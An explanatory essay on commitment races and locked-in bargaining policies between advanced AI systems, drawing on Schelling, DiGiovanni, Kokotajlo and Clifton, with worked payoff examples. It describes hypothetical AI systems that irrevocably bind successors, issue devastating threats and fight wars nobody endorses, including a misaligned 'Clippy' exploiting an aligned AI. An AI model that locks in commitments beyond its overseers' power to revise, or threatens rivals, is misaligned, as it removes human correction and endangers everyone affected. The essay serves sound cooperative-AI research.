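# Locked-in bargaining policies and advanced AI: the catastrophic risk, and whether deferring to wiser successors would reduce it

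## What is a bargaining policy, and how could an AI system lock one in?

A bargaining policy is a rule that sets out, for each situation an agent may face, what it demands, what it accepts, and what it does if the two sides cannot agree. People hold such rules loosely. A union may resolve to strike if offered less than a certain wage, but its leaders may still reconsider on the eve of the strike. An advanced AI system might be able to lock one in by building it into itself or its successor so that nobody can change it afterwards. Two systems with incompatible policies could then end up in a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

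Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, think this danger is worth preparing for. One proposed remedy is deferral, which means leaving the difficult bargaining questions open for a successor to settle. A successor is any later decision-maker that inherits an agent's resources and commitments, whether a newer AI system, a modified version of the same one, or later humans. Most work on the subject is theory about systems that do not exist yet.

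### Dividing 100 units

Bargaining in this literature covers more than haggling over a price. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Thomas Schelling, 1960) argues that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends on what the other does. The bargaining may be explicit, as when a negotiator offers a concession, or tacit, as when an army gives up territory and waits to see the response. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) uses the word for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation, diplomacy between national AI projects, and the division of computing power among people with a stake in it.

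In a simple bargaining game, Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, bargaining fails and each gets its disagreement outcome, which can be anything from walking away to open conflict. Suppose walking away leaves both with nothing, while a fight destroys the 100 units and takes another 50 from each side. If Alice insists on 50, Bob insists on 70 and both would fight rather than walk away, each ends up with minus 50. Alice could have had 30 by accepting Bob's demand, or Bob could have had 50 by accepting hers.

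The rules of the game don't determine a right division. Alice does best by asking for 30 if Bob is certain to demand 70, and for 60 if he is certain to demand 40. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes the general difficulty. Both parties prefer any deal within a certain range to no deal, but at any point in that range at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it. Each side therefore acts on its guess about what the other will accept, and the other's behaviour depends on a guess about the first.

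### Commitments: credible, conditional and partial

Schelling looked for a solution in tactics, above all in deliberately giving up one's own freedom to concede. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it at work repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

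His main example is a house sale in which the buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he won't go higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that.

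The bet is a credible commitment, a restriction on one's own future conduct that others can verify and that one cannot easily undo. It gains the buyer nothing if the seller never hears about it, or if it is easy to cancel. Schelling pointed out that the seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to have the bet called off. Threats also show why credibility matters, and the Effective Altruism Foundation describes the standard case in its 2019 research agenda on conflict and advanced AI. Once the target has refused to give in, carrying out the threat only hurts the threatener, so a target who expects the threatener to reason this way can ignore the threat. The threat is harder to ignore if the threatener has removed the option of backing down.

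Some commitments are unconditional ("I will demand 70"). Schelling showed that a deterrent threat cannot take this form, because a party that binds itself to one action whatever the other side does has only moved first. To deter, it has to bind itself to one action if the other side holds back and another if it does not. AI systems might respond to each other's commitments as well as to each other's acts. In this literature, a conditional commitment is one whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. DiGiovanni gives a simplified example, which fits the 100-unit game. Alice's rule is to demand everything if she can prove that Bob's policy would eventually accept that, and otherwise to take no less than 50 and fight if they disagree. She gets 100 if Bob accepts anything, splits evenly with him if he asks for 50, and fights him if he is bound to demand 70 whatever happens.

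A partial commitment rules out some of the policies an agent could end up with and leaves the rest open. For example, an agent that commits to never accepting less than 50 can still decide whether to ask for 50 or 90, and how to respond to a refusal.

Schelling observed that if everyone could commit at will, the first firm offer would win. He also considered parties who bargain by letter, where a letter binds its writer from the moment of signing. Both may sign before either letter arrives, binding themselves to incompatible positions. Later writers call the underlying pressure a commitment race, in which each party gains by committing before the other does, and so commits before it has thought or learned enough.

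### What an AI system could do that a person cannot

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. They stake their reputations, stir up public opinion or get a legislature to limit their options, and even the parties are often unsure how binding these commitments are. AI systems might have better ways to commit themselves.

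An AI system could bind a successor to a bargaining policy. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an AI deploying subagents (other AI systems that act on its behalf) bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. Schelling described a similar strategy for humans, in which a negotiator is sent with visible instructions that are difficult or impossible to change. But a human negotiator can disobey, and the other side cannot check the instructions by inspecting the negotiator's brain.

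The system could also modify itself. An agent that comes to care about never yielding to threats needs no outside penalty to keep it from yielding. Both DiGiovanni and the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore count a change to an agent's values or decision procedure as a commitment. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, is one way to make such a change.

An AI system could also let others inspect its code. The Effective Altruism Foundation takes its model of this from Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 introduced program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. He applied them to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In an ordinary single round, players can't make their cooperation depend on the other's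 choice, but Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

These capabilities have not been observed. The 2019 agenda and the later work present them as things advanced systems might be able to do. The Effective Altruism Foundation also lists reasons why credibility could be harder for AI systems than for people. AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger. Others can believe their commitments only to the extent that they can understand the systems' inner workings. And the code a system shows may not match what it then does. For example, if two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons, a program that outputs "cooperate" does not guarantee that the robot presses the right button.

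### DiGiovanni's two-phase model

DiGiovanni builds on program games but drops several of their assumptions to model such bargaining more realistically. In his model, two agents each commit to a program, which is a bargaining policy that takes information about the other agent's program as an input. The model divides time at T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. T depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, so it need not be a deadline set from outside.

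At any time before T, an agent can do one of three things:

1. Commit. The agent accepts some constraint on the program it will use, up to and including the choice of a single program, makes the constraint verifiable and tries to tell the other agent. The news may take time to arrive. The constraint can be quite indirect: the agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor, or put strong norms of even-handed bargaining into a model spec (the document that sets out how an AI model should behave) that others can audit.
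2. Open or close an information channel, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it would learn whether the other has committed. Closing one can serve as a defence against a counterpart who commits only in order to influence it.
3. Prepare, which covers everything else, from thinking harder about strategy to developing new ways of committing.

After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands or offers, along with its policy for when bargaining fails. The exchange ends when the two agree on compatible demands and split the resource, or when they lock in incompatible demands and each carries out its policy for that case. A program can reason strategically instead of just demanding a fixed amount, and it can consider, for example, whether third parties are watching or whether the other program is unconditionally bound to a demand.

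Whether Alice and Bob fight can depend on when Bob learns of her commitment. Suppose Alice first commits to accepting no less than 50 and leaves everything else open. Bob learns of this and settles on a program that asks for 50 from anyone with such a floor and 70 from everyone else. Alice then adopts the conditional rule described earlier. Once each has verified the other's program, T has passed. Alice's program finds no proof that Bob's would give up everything, so both ask for 50 and they split. If Bob instead learns of Alice's floor a day late, after he has bound himself to 70, they fight, even though Alice made the same commitment.

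DiGiovanni acknowledges several simplifications in his model. All commitments are fully credible, and neither side has private information (facts it knows and the other does not, such as its own strength). Only two agents interact at a time, so neither has a reputation with third parties to protect. The model also leaves out the choices of the humans who build the systems. Excluding private information is a major simplification, because the Effective Altruism Foundation names it as one of the two standard explanations for war between rational parties (the other is the inability to commit credibly to a settlement). DiGiovanni expects that including it would not much change which remedies look most promising, but he does not argue for this.

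He does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility, can rewrite themselves in fine detail, or can read each other's source code. Their abilities can change over time. They can commit at different moments and in stages, whereas Tennenholtz's players choose their programs simultaneously. He also leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify its commitments.

Most importantly, DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to what the others actually do. In the 100-unit game, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium. Leaving aside equilibria in which the parties randomise, assuming equilibrium play therefore means assuming that the demands are compatible, which rules out conflict from the start.

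In a follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why he drops the assumption. He argues that the range of possible conditional commitments is so wide that each agent will be seriously uncertain about the other's choice, and that an agent may have reason not to find out before it commits. A serious objection is that rational players who learn from experience come to predict one another, and economists have proved formal results supporting this. DiGiovanni answers that an AI system's record in lower-stakes disputes, with courts in the background, may be a poor guide to what it will do in a very large dispute without them. His answer seems right for a first encounter of this kind, but it is weaker for systems that have bargained with each other many times over similar stakes. He claims only that agents this capable may fail to coordinate.

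### Three decision theories

How an agent bargains depends partly on its decision theory, which is its standard for what makes a choice good. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act with the best expected outcome, weighing each outcome by how likely it is given that act, whether or not the act causes it. Under updateless decision theory, it chooses a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation, judging policies as if it had not yet observed anything. It then keeps to that policy even when later information makes a departure look better.

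The three can disagree in the 100-unit game. Suppose Alice faces a near-copy of herself and neither can see the other's demand in advance. On the causal theory, the copy's demand is a fact she has to guess, and if she guesses 40, she should ask for 60. On the evidential theory, her asking for 60 is strong evidence that the copy is asking for 60 too, so asking for 50 looks better. Now suppose she faces Bob instead and learns that he has already bound himself to 70. On both the causal and evidential theories, she should take 30, because that is better than minus 50. An updateless Alice might refuse and fight, if a policy of refusing looked best beforehand because it would probably have discouraged Bob from binding himself at all.

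Some writers hold that an updateless agent doesn't need commitments in the usual sense. DiGiovanni and the Center on Long-Term Risk set that dispute aside and treat resolving to decide updatelessly as a commitment.

### Lock-in and path dependence

Most human commitments leave some chance to undo them. Schelling noted that after a threat fails to deter, there is usually an interval before anyone carries it out, during which both sides want to undo the commitment. They may fail because different ways of undoing it favour different sides, but a negotiator can help an opponent back down by reinterpreting what the opponent said earlier. A bargaining policy is locked in when no such interval remains and nobody can revise the policy, not even an agent that has come to see it as a mistake.

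Path dependence is weaker than lock-in. An early choice makes some later outcomes much more likely, but change stays possible. A company that trains its first model to bargain hard, and then uses that model to help train the next, may end up with a series of models that bargain hard, even though no one ruled out a different course. The Center on Long-Term Risk draws this distinction for decision theory. Later systems may inherit the attitudes of earlier systems and of the people who built them, even if nothing has locked them in, because an agent's views on decision theory tend not to correct themselves.

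*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of goals and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill lists AI-enforced institutions and lasting self-modification among the developments that could give early choices extremely persistent effects, though he is not very confident that they will come about. Both works concern values and institutions in general. A bargaining policy involves much less to preserve, and it can cause harm the first time it meets an incompatible one.

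## How could two capable agents commit themselves to a disaster that neither wants?

Capable agents have good reason to avoid binding themselves to incompatible policies, so some opposing pressure would have to lead them to do it. The best-known account of that pressure is *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He argues that committing first is so advantageous that agents may commit before they understand what they are committing to. The argument is informal, and he describes his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

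### Why commit first, and why before thinking

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their options, regardless of how those options came about, and calls them cowards and bullies. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if the threatener created the danger on purpose, because by then refusing would only make things worse. It also makes threats whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating.

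In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. The same happens when Alice and Bob divide 100 units. If Alice commits to demanding 60 and Bob finds out before he commits to anything, the best he can do is take 40. He could have protected himself by first committing never to accept less than 50, so moving early helps the defender as much as the attacker.

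Reputation usually keeps this in check. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect to lose it again next week, so they have a reason to refuse. But a single dispute can be so large that its outcome matters more than any later one. Kokotajlo adds that repeated dealings are no guarantee either. He cites the folk theorem, a game theory result showing that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including very lopsided ones.

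Which agent moves "first" here depends on how much each knows about the other when it decides, not on who acts earlier. Suppose Bob can predict on Monday that Alice will bind herself to 60 on Tuesday, whatever he does. Alice has in effect moved first, because Bob already has to adapt to her.

This is why each agent in the race gains by cutting its thinking short. If Alice reasons about Bob for long enough to predict that he will hold out for 70, she will settle for 30. If she had bound herself before working that out, she could not have given way. And if Bob expects her to keep thinking and adapt to whatever she discovers, he has a reason to hold out.

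Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where parties who may never communicate bargain by predicting or simulating each other. Neither side can bluff, because each can see the other's reasoning. He also thinks agents would have strong incentives to become updateless early, which amounts to making a great many commitments at once based on whatever they believe at the time. Acausal bargaining is speculative, but the basic argument requires only agents that can learn about each other and bind themselves.

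Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns while a pot grows. On each turn, a player either passes or ends the game by taking the larger share of the pot. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does. Agents in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each has a reason to commit a little sooner than the rest.

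If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, they may act like two drivers in a game of Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels at once. Kokotajlo has some sympathy for anyone who makes this kind of mistake. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems would carry out brutal threats or fight ruinous wars as rarely as people do today. An AI system might bind itself to something as devastating as punishing a single offence for ever, and others might believe its commitment more readily than a person's, though both points assume abilities that nobody has yet observed. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and a system that does not expect to meet other powerful agents has little reason to protect its reputation.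 Kokotajlo also points out that people do make such threats and fight such wars, especially where no authority stands above them.

### Two successors that both demand 60

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes a simple case in which two AI systems contest a resource and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each system can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may therefore lock in their demands before discovering that the other has done the same, and the two demands can't both be met.

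Neither system has to be malicious for this to happen, and 60% is not an outrageous demand. The disaster results from the delay, as it did when Bob learned of Alice's floor a day late.

Faster verification would therefore help, but might not be enough. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that each side has an incentive to choose its demand without knowing the other's, because an agent that waits to find out loses the chance to influence the bargain with its own commitment.

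### How likely would a clash have to be before committing stopped paying?

These numbers are invented for illustration. In a simplified version of the 100-unit game, Alice and Bob each either commit to 60 or wait, without knowing the other's choice. If only one commits, the other yields and gets 40, and the one who committed gets 60. If both wait, they get 50 each. If both commit, the conflict leaves each of them with d.

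Let p be the chance, in Alice's estimation, that Bob commits. Committing gives her 60 if he waits and d if he commits, so on average she gets 60(1 − p) + dp. Waiting gives her 50(1 − p) + 40p. Committing is better when

p < 10 / (50 − d).

If conflict destroys everything at stake but does no further harm, d is 0, and she should commit as long as she thinks Bob's chance of committing is below 20%. If conflict is catastrophic and d is −950, she should commit only if she thinks that chance is below 1%.

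The game has two equilibria in which one side commits and the other waits. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side commits with the probability p that leaves the other indifferent between committing and waiting. The probability that both commit is therefore p squared.

| Payoff to each if both commit (d) | Probability that each commits | Probability that both commit | Average payoff to each |
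|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| −50 | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| −950 | 1% | 0.01% | 49.9 |

In this equilibrium, making conflict worse makes it so much rarer that both sides do better on average. Agents with accurate beliefs about each other would almost never end up in a catastrophic conflict. Such conflict is therefore a worry mainly because agents may be mistaken about each other.

The mistakes can look reasonable. Suppose d is −950 and each side thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the other will commit. Each expects to gain about 5 units by committing instead of waiting, so both commit and each gets −950. Experience would not easily correct such a belief. If 1% of agents commit in disputes like this one, an observer who watched 100 agents would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of them commit.

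The model leaves out a good deal, including the choice of how much to demand, which it fixes at 60. If an agent can commit to 50 + g and a side that waits will still yield, the threshold becomes g / (50 − d). With d at −950, a commitment to 95 is worth making if the chance of a clash is below 4.5%. Greedier demands can therefore justify a higher risk of a clash, although a real counterpart might well refuse to accept only 5.

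It also assumes that conflict is equally bad for both sides. If a fight would leave Bob with 30, he should commit whenever he thinks Alice's chance of committing is below 50%. If it would leave him with more than 40, he should commit whatever she does. Alice would then be wise to wait, but she may not know how little he has to lose. DiGiovanni argues more generally in his 2023 essay that agents with sufficiently extreme preferences or beliefs may find the risk of conflict worth taking.

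The model also treats Alice's choice as independent of Bob's. Near-copies that reason evidentially might therefore be more cautious than the model suggests. Similar agents that ignore their similarity may make the same mistake together. Finally, the model has one moment of choice and no opportunity to learn, so it leaves out the race that leads up to the collision.

### Promising to back down

Two AI systems would never fight if each demanded 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its research agenda that each system might keep its commitment unconditional because it expects the other to exploit this exception by demanding more.

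The same illustrative numbers show why. A side that makes a demand with an escape clause gets 60 against a side that waits and 40 against a side that has firmly committed to 60. If two such demands cancel out and leave an even split, making one looks better than waiting, because it sometimes gains 10 units and never leads to a fight.

Now suppose everyone has adopted the escape clause. An agent that drops its clause gets 60 when it meets one that keeps its clause, and the other agent gets 40. If both drop their clauses, each gets d. These are the payoffs of the original game, with keeping the clause in place of waiting, so agents are tempted to drop it at the same thresholds. If d is −950, a firm commitment is again worth making when the chance of meeting another is below 1%.

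Escape clauses can still be useful. An agent confident that its own clause won't change what others demand should prefer the clause to an unconditional demand, because the clause protects it from any counterpart that has already committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk claims only that agents might find reasons not to use one. How much that matters depends on how closely agents expect others to study their policies.

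### When both sides are trying to be fair

So far Alice and Bob have sought an advantage, but Kokotajlo describes a conflict that could arise between agents that only want to avoid exploitation. Two AI systems think for a while about commitment races, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, because one thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

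The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are standard answers in economics to how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for, and makes that fraction as large as the resources allow.

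The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions often agree. If Alice and Bob divide 100 units, value them equally and get nothing without a deal, both solutions give them 50 each. But suppose Bob has no use for more than 50 units. If x is Alice's gain and y is Bob's, then x + y can be at most 100 and y at most 50. The product xy is still largest at (50, 50), so the Nash solution stays the same. Alice could gain at most 100 and Bob at most 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice twice as much as Bob, or about (66.7, 33.3). Each gets two thirds of their maximum.

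Each side can defend the solution that favours it. Bob can say that they would have split evenly if he'd had a use for all 100 units, and that ruling out divisions they would not have chosen anyway is no reason to give him less. Alice can say that an even split gives Bob everything he could want and her only half of what she could want, so equal sacrifice means giving her more. Economists have not settled which principle should take precedence, and both parties may be arguing in good faith.

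If Alice commits to 66.7 and Bob to 50, their demands add up to 116.7 and they fight. If they had each adopted the other's principle, Alice would ask for 50 and Bob for 33.3, and 16.7 units would go unclaimed. Whether they clash therefore depends on which agent holds which principle. If each chose between the two principles by tossing a coin, they would clash a quarter of the time. They would clash more often if each tended to be more convinced by the principle that favours it, as people often are.

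The example has only two principles and a simple dispute. Real parties could also disagree about what each would get without a deal, which both solutions take as their starting point. More thought before committing could reveal the disagreement and let the parties look for a compromise, but the commitment race rewards agents for skipping that thought.

### Wouldn't very intelligent agents see the trap?

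Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligent system might foresee this danger, as human readers can, and still fail to avoid it. An agent would weigh the benefit of learning more against the benefit of committing early, which pushes it to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. Even a system that is generally wiser than people might lack some piece of understanding when it commits.

Another objection is that an AI system that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other foolish arguments of the same form, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but does not want to count on it. The calculation above gives a better reason to doubt this objection. An agent that commits because it thinks the chance of a clash is below the threshold is reasoning correctly from an inaccurate estimate of what another mind will do.

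DiGiovanni draws a similar distinction between a strategy that turns out to have been best and one that was best given what the agent knew when it chose. After any costly conflict, the parties can point to a deal that both would have preferred, but that doesn't mean either chose badly beforehand. One such deal he mentions divides the resource according to each side's chance of winning a fight. But if fighting is costly enough, both sides would also be better off letting Alice take nearly everything, or letting Bob do so, so they can agree that some deal is better than war and still not know which one to accept.

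For the same reason, he argues, skill at other problems does not imply skill at this one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players agree on which outcome to aim for, and more capable systems should be better at building the conditional commitments that achieve it. But when Alice wants a 60–40 split and Bob wants 40–60, they disagree about which outcome to aim for. If both are more capable, each may use the extra ability to press for a larger share.

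A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay asked why people couldn't leave these technical problems to the AI systems. DiGiovanni agreed that some can wait, but he thought commitment races were surprisingly subtle and unlike the problems a generally intelligent system would have had reason to reflect on. He called it complacent to assume that early systems will definitely handle them better than people who have specialised in them. He argues this by inference and offers no measurements of how the different skills correlate in actual systems. He also expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and notes that hawkish demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer counterparts will accept them.

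### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

One popular answer to commitment races is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. Suppose Alice thinks 50 is fair and Bob demands 60. If refusal leaves both with nothing, she can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. Bob then expects slightly less than 50, so he gains nothing by demanding more than 50. If both would instead lose 950 after a refusal, she needs to refuse only about 1% of the time to make his demand unprofitable.

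This is much safer than always refusing. Even if Bob has committed to 60 without looking at Alice's policy, they will usually reach an agreement. But the policy deters Bob only if he takes it into account before he commits, and DiGiovanni asks why Alice should be confident that he will. She deliberately doesn't adjust her own policy to his because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and Bob may reason the same way.

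DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that capable agents will all end up reasoning about bargaining in the same way, so Alice may not be able to rely on Bob to adopt the Fair Policy on his own. Agents may face high-stakes bargains long before they have reached the limits of their ability. Two agents that share a decision theory may still model the problem differently, or focus on different evidence about their counterparts. There may also be no single best method, since one that works well against one population of counterparts may work badly against another, and agents with different histories could then learn different habits. They would also have to agree on what is fair, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky example shows how they might not.

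The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure for agents that disagree about fairness. Each first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If the other refuses, the agent makes a series of further offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other too, until the two agents' offers meet. The final deal wastes something but is better than a fight, and neither side benefits from starting with a more selfish idea of what is fair.

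DiGiovanni agrees that these properties are attractive, but he thinks some agents might decline to take part. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down without the procedure. Clippy reasons that if it signs up, Friendly will no longer fear a costly conflict and will demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure. But Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than verifying a fixed demand.

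### Does updatelessness remove the problem?

Some people argue that an updateless agent doesn't need to race to commit first. They say it can think for as long as it likes and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, ignoring any information that would weaken its bargaining position.

Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its plan when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not thought of. If Alice would fight Bob only because she never thought of the Nash solution, this could prevent the fight. DiGiovanni accepts that it could prevent some mistakes, if the agent can really decide this way at the critical moment and can convince others that it will. He considers both of these big assumptions.

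Alice and Bob can still end up in disaster if both are updateless and deliberately keep their demands from influencing each other. They are then back in a game of simultaneous Chicken, in which each is bolder the more it expects the other to swerve. Those expectations come from the agents' initial beliefs, which may not match.

In the illustration with d at −950, two updateless agents that each began with a 0.5% estimate would both commit. Even if they later found good evidence that the estimate was wrong, they would not act on it, because they ignore such evidence for strategic reasons. Updatelessness thus removes the pressure to stop thinking, but the agents can still make incompatible demands.

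### An easy solution, and its possible flaw

The boldest reply is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 about acausal bargaining between artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe, which learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other. The post argues that these systems are under no real pressure to hurry. An agent can think carefully about its commitment as long as it chooses before it simulates the other side, and before its own deliberations would take too much computation for anyone else to simulate.

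Both sides would still commit without seeing the other's commitment, so the author proposed a way to limit the damage if their demands add up to more than the whole. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They begin with 50% each, so each destroys 1 point of the other's share. Both then have 49%, which is 2 points short of their target, and the shortfall triggers further destruction. This repeats, but the amounts destroyed shrink, and both end up with 47%.

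The additional punishment deters larger demands. If each side only cut the other back to 49%, a party could demand 70% at no extra risk, in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for 30%.

The author soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%. The solution depended on each side being able to choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other could already influence the choice. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

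The flaw concerns agents that make a demand and remove their own ability to negotiate, each becoming a "rock with an ultimatum". The original argument relied on the assumption that no intelligent agent would gain by doing this, because the other side would make its own commitment before finding out. But an agent might add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to any rock that became one without foreseeing the exception. This appears to have no downside, because it improves the outcome of meeting such rocks and, since they didn't foresee it, gives nobody a reason to become one. If many agents reason this way, however, becoming a rock may again be a winning strategy for anyone who does it without knowing that it wins, and the race may return.

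The author withdrew only part of the proposal and still thought the destruction rule could stop a small overlap from escalating into disaster, provided both sides use it. Applied to two demands of 60, the rule would leave each side with 20. In the illustration, replacing a d of −950 with 20 makes committing attractive whenever the chance of a clash is below a third, so clashes would become more common. Agents with accurate beliefs would do slightly worse in the mixed equilibrium, averaging 46.7 each instead of 49.9. But if both wrongly expected the other to wait, each would end up 30 units below an even split, rather than 1,000 below without the rule.

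## Why count this as a separate risk, and not as misalignment or ordinary war?

People who work on AI alignment, or on preventing war, could reasonably regard locked-in bargaining policies as a small part of their own subject. The argument for treating the danger separately has four premises:

1. Early AI systems may be able to bind their successors before they can bargain well.
2. The mistake may be irreversible.
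3. The resulting conflict can be worse for every party than conceding would have been.
4. Aligning each system with the wishes of the people it acts for does not prevent the conflict.

If all four are true, alignment research could succeed without removing the danger. The most detailed analysis of that possibility is a 2022 series of three posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

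### Binding too early

Nobody knows in what order AI systems will acquire the relevant abilities. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a period in which systems can start destructive conflicts but cannot yet design complete successors, modify themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. Such systems might well fight, but they would have little power to lock in a bargaining policy. The premise about timing requires a different order, in which systems can bind their successors before they have good judgement about bargaining.

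That order is possible because binding a successor may be easier than proving to others that one has done so. A company might train its next model never to accept less than 60 units out of 100, but have no way to show a rival what the training did. The policy would then win few concessions, because the rival could doubt that it existed, but could still lead to a fight. Clifton argues that better methods of proof would not solve the whole problem, because agents would still sometimes have to commit without knowing each other's commitments.

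Governments have already bound themselves through machines that could not bargain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. The system was largely irrevocable once triggered, which made the promise of retaliation believable.

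Irreversibility is therefore often something the committing party wants. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to AI systems. But they also count a restriction as a commitment if breaking it only carries a penalty. If Alice would lose 10 units by cancelling her policy and 950 by going to war, she will cancel when war is the alternative. Only the strongest commitments amount to lock-in, although a weaker one can still do permanent damage if fighting starts before anyone reviews it.

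The claim that conflict is worse for everyone than conceding is also not always true. Clifton calls a conflict "costly" if some other outcome would have been better for all the parties. Suppose a fight would leave Alice with 60 units and giving in to Bob would leave her with 30. The fight may be costly by Clifton's definition, but she still does better by fighting than by giving in.

Bargaining can also fail if one party doesn't mind conflict. An agent might be spiteful and value harm to its rival, or unforgiving and prefer punishing its rival endlessly to accepting any settlement but its own. Clifton thinks the extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions reduce the number of deals that an agent prefers to fighting. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit.

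### When alignment would not be enough

Clifton and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for technical work on AI conflict to achieve something that general work on alignment and capabilities would not.

One reason to count this as a separate risk is that AGI systems would not always avoid conflict on their own. They could fail to avoid it because at least one of them does not see conflict as harmful to its interests, or because systems capable enough to wage a destructive conflict are not capable enough to avoid it.

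The other is that intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing the risk. It is insufficient if systems that try to do what their overseers want could still start a conflict the overseers would not endorse, and unnecessary if people could make conflict less likely even after alignment had failed. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary, separate work on conflict would be redundant.

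Unendorsed conflict is conflict that results from decisions that none of the systems' human principals would endorse after appropriate reflection. Suppose Alice's owner orders her to attack Bob for profit, and would stand by the order after thinking it through. That conflict is endorsed, and the problem lies with the owner. Now suppose the owner approved a rule never to accept less than 50 because it sounded harmless, and the rule led to a war that the owner would have rejected on reflection. If Bob's owner would have rejected it too, the conflict is unendorsed, even though Alice's owner approved the rule. The definition is vague, since it is hard to say what counts as appropriate reflection.

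A distinction drawn by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger helps explain how aligned systems could end up in such a conflict. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principals want, and capability-robust if it performs well by its own standards after deployment. A system can be intent-aligned without being capability-robust. Intent-aligned systems would fight an unendorsed conflict only if at least one of them lacked some ability needed for cooperation, or misunderstood what its overseer wants in matters of cooperation. Consulting the overseer would also have to fail to prevent the conflict.

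A system may misunderstand how bad its overseer thinks a war would be, or how the overseer would want to think about a difficult bargaining problem. The second is harder to learn because many people have never considered the question. But a system could understand its overseer perfectly and still misjudge its rival. If Alice and Bob each know that their owners dread war, but each commits to 60 because it thinks the other will probably yield, their goals are not the cause of the result.

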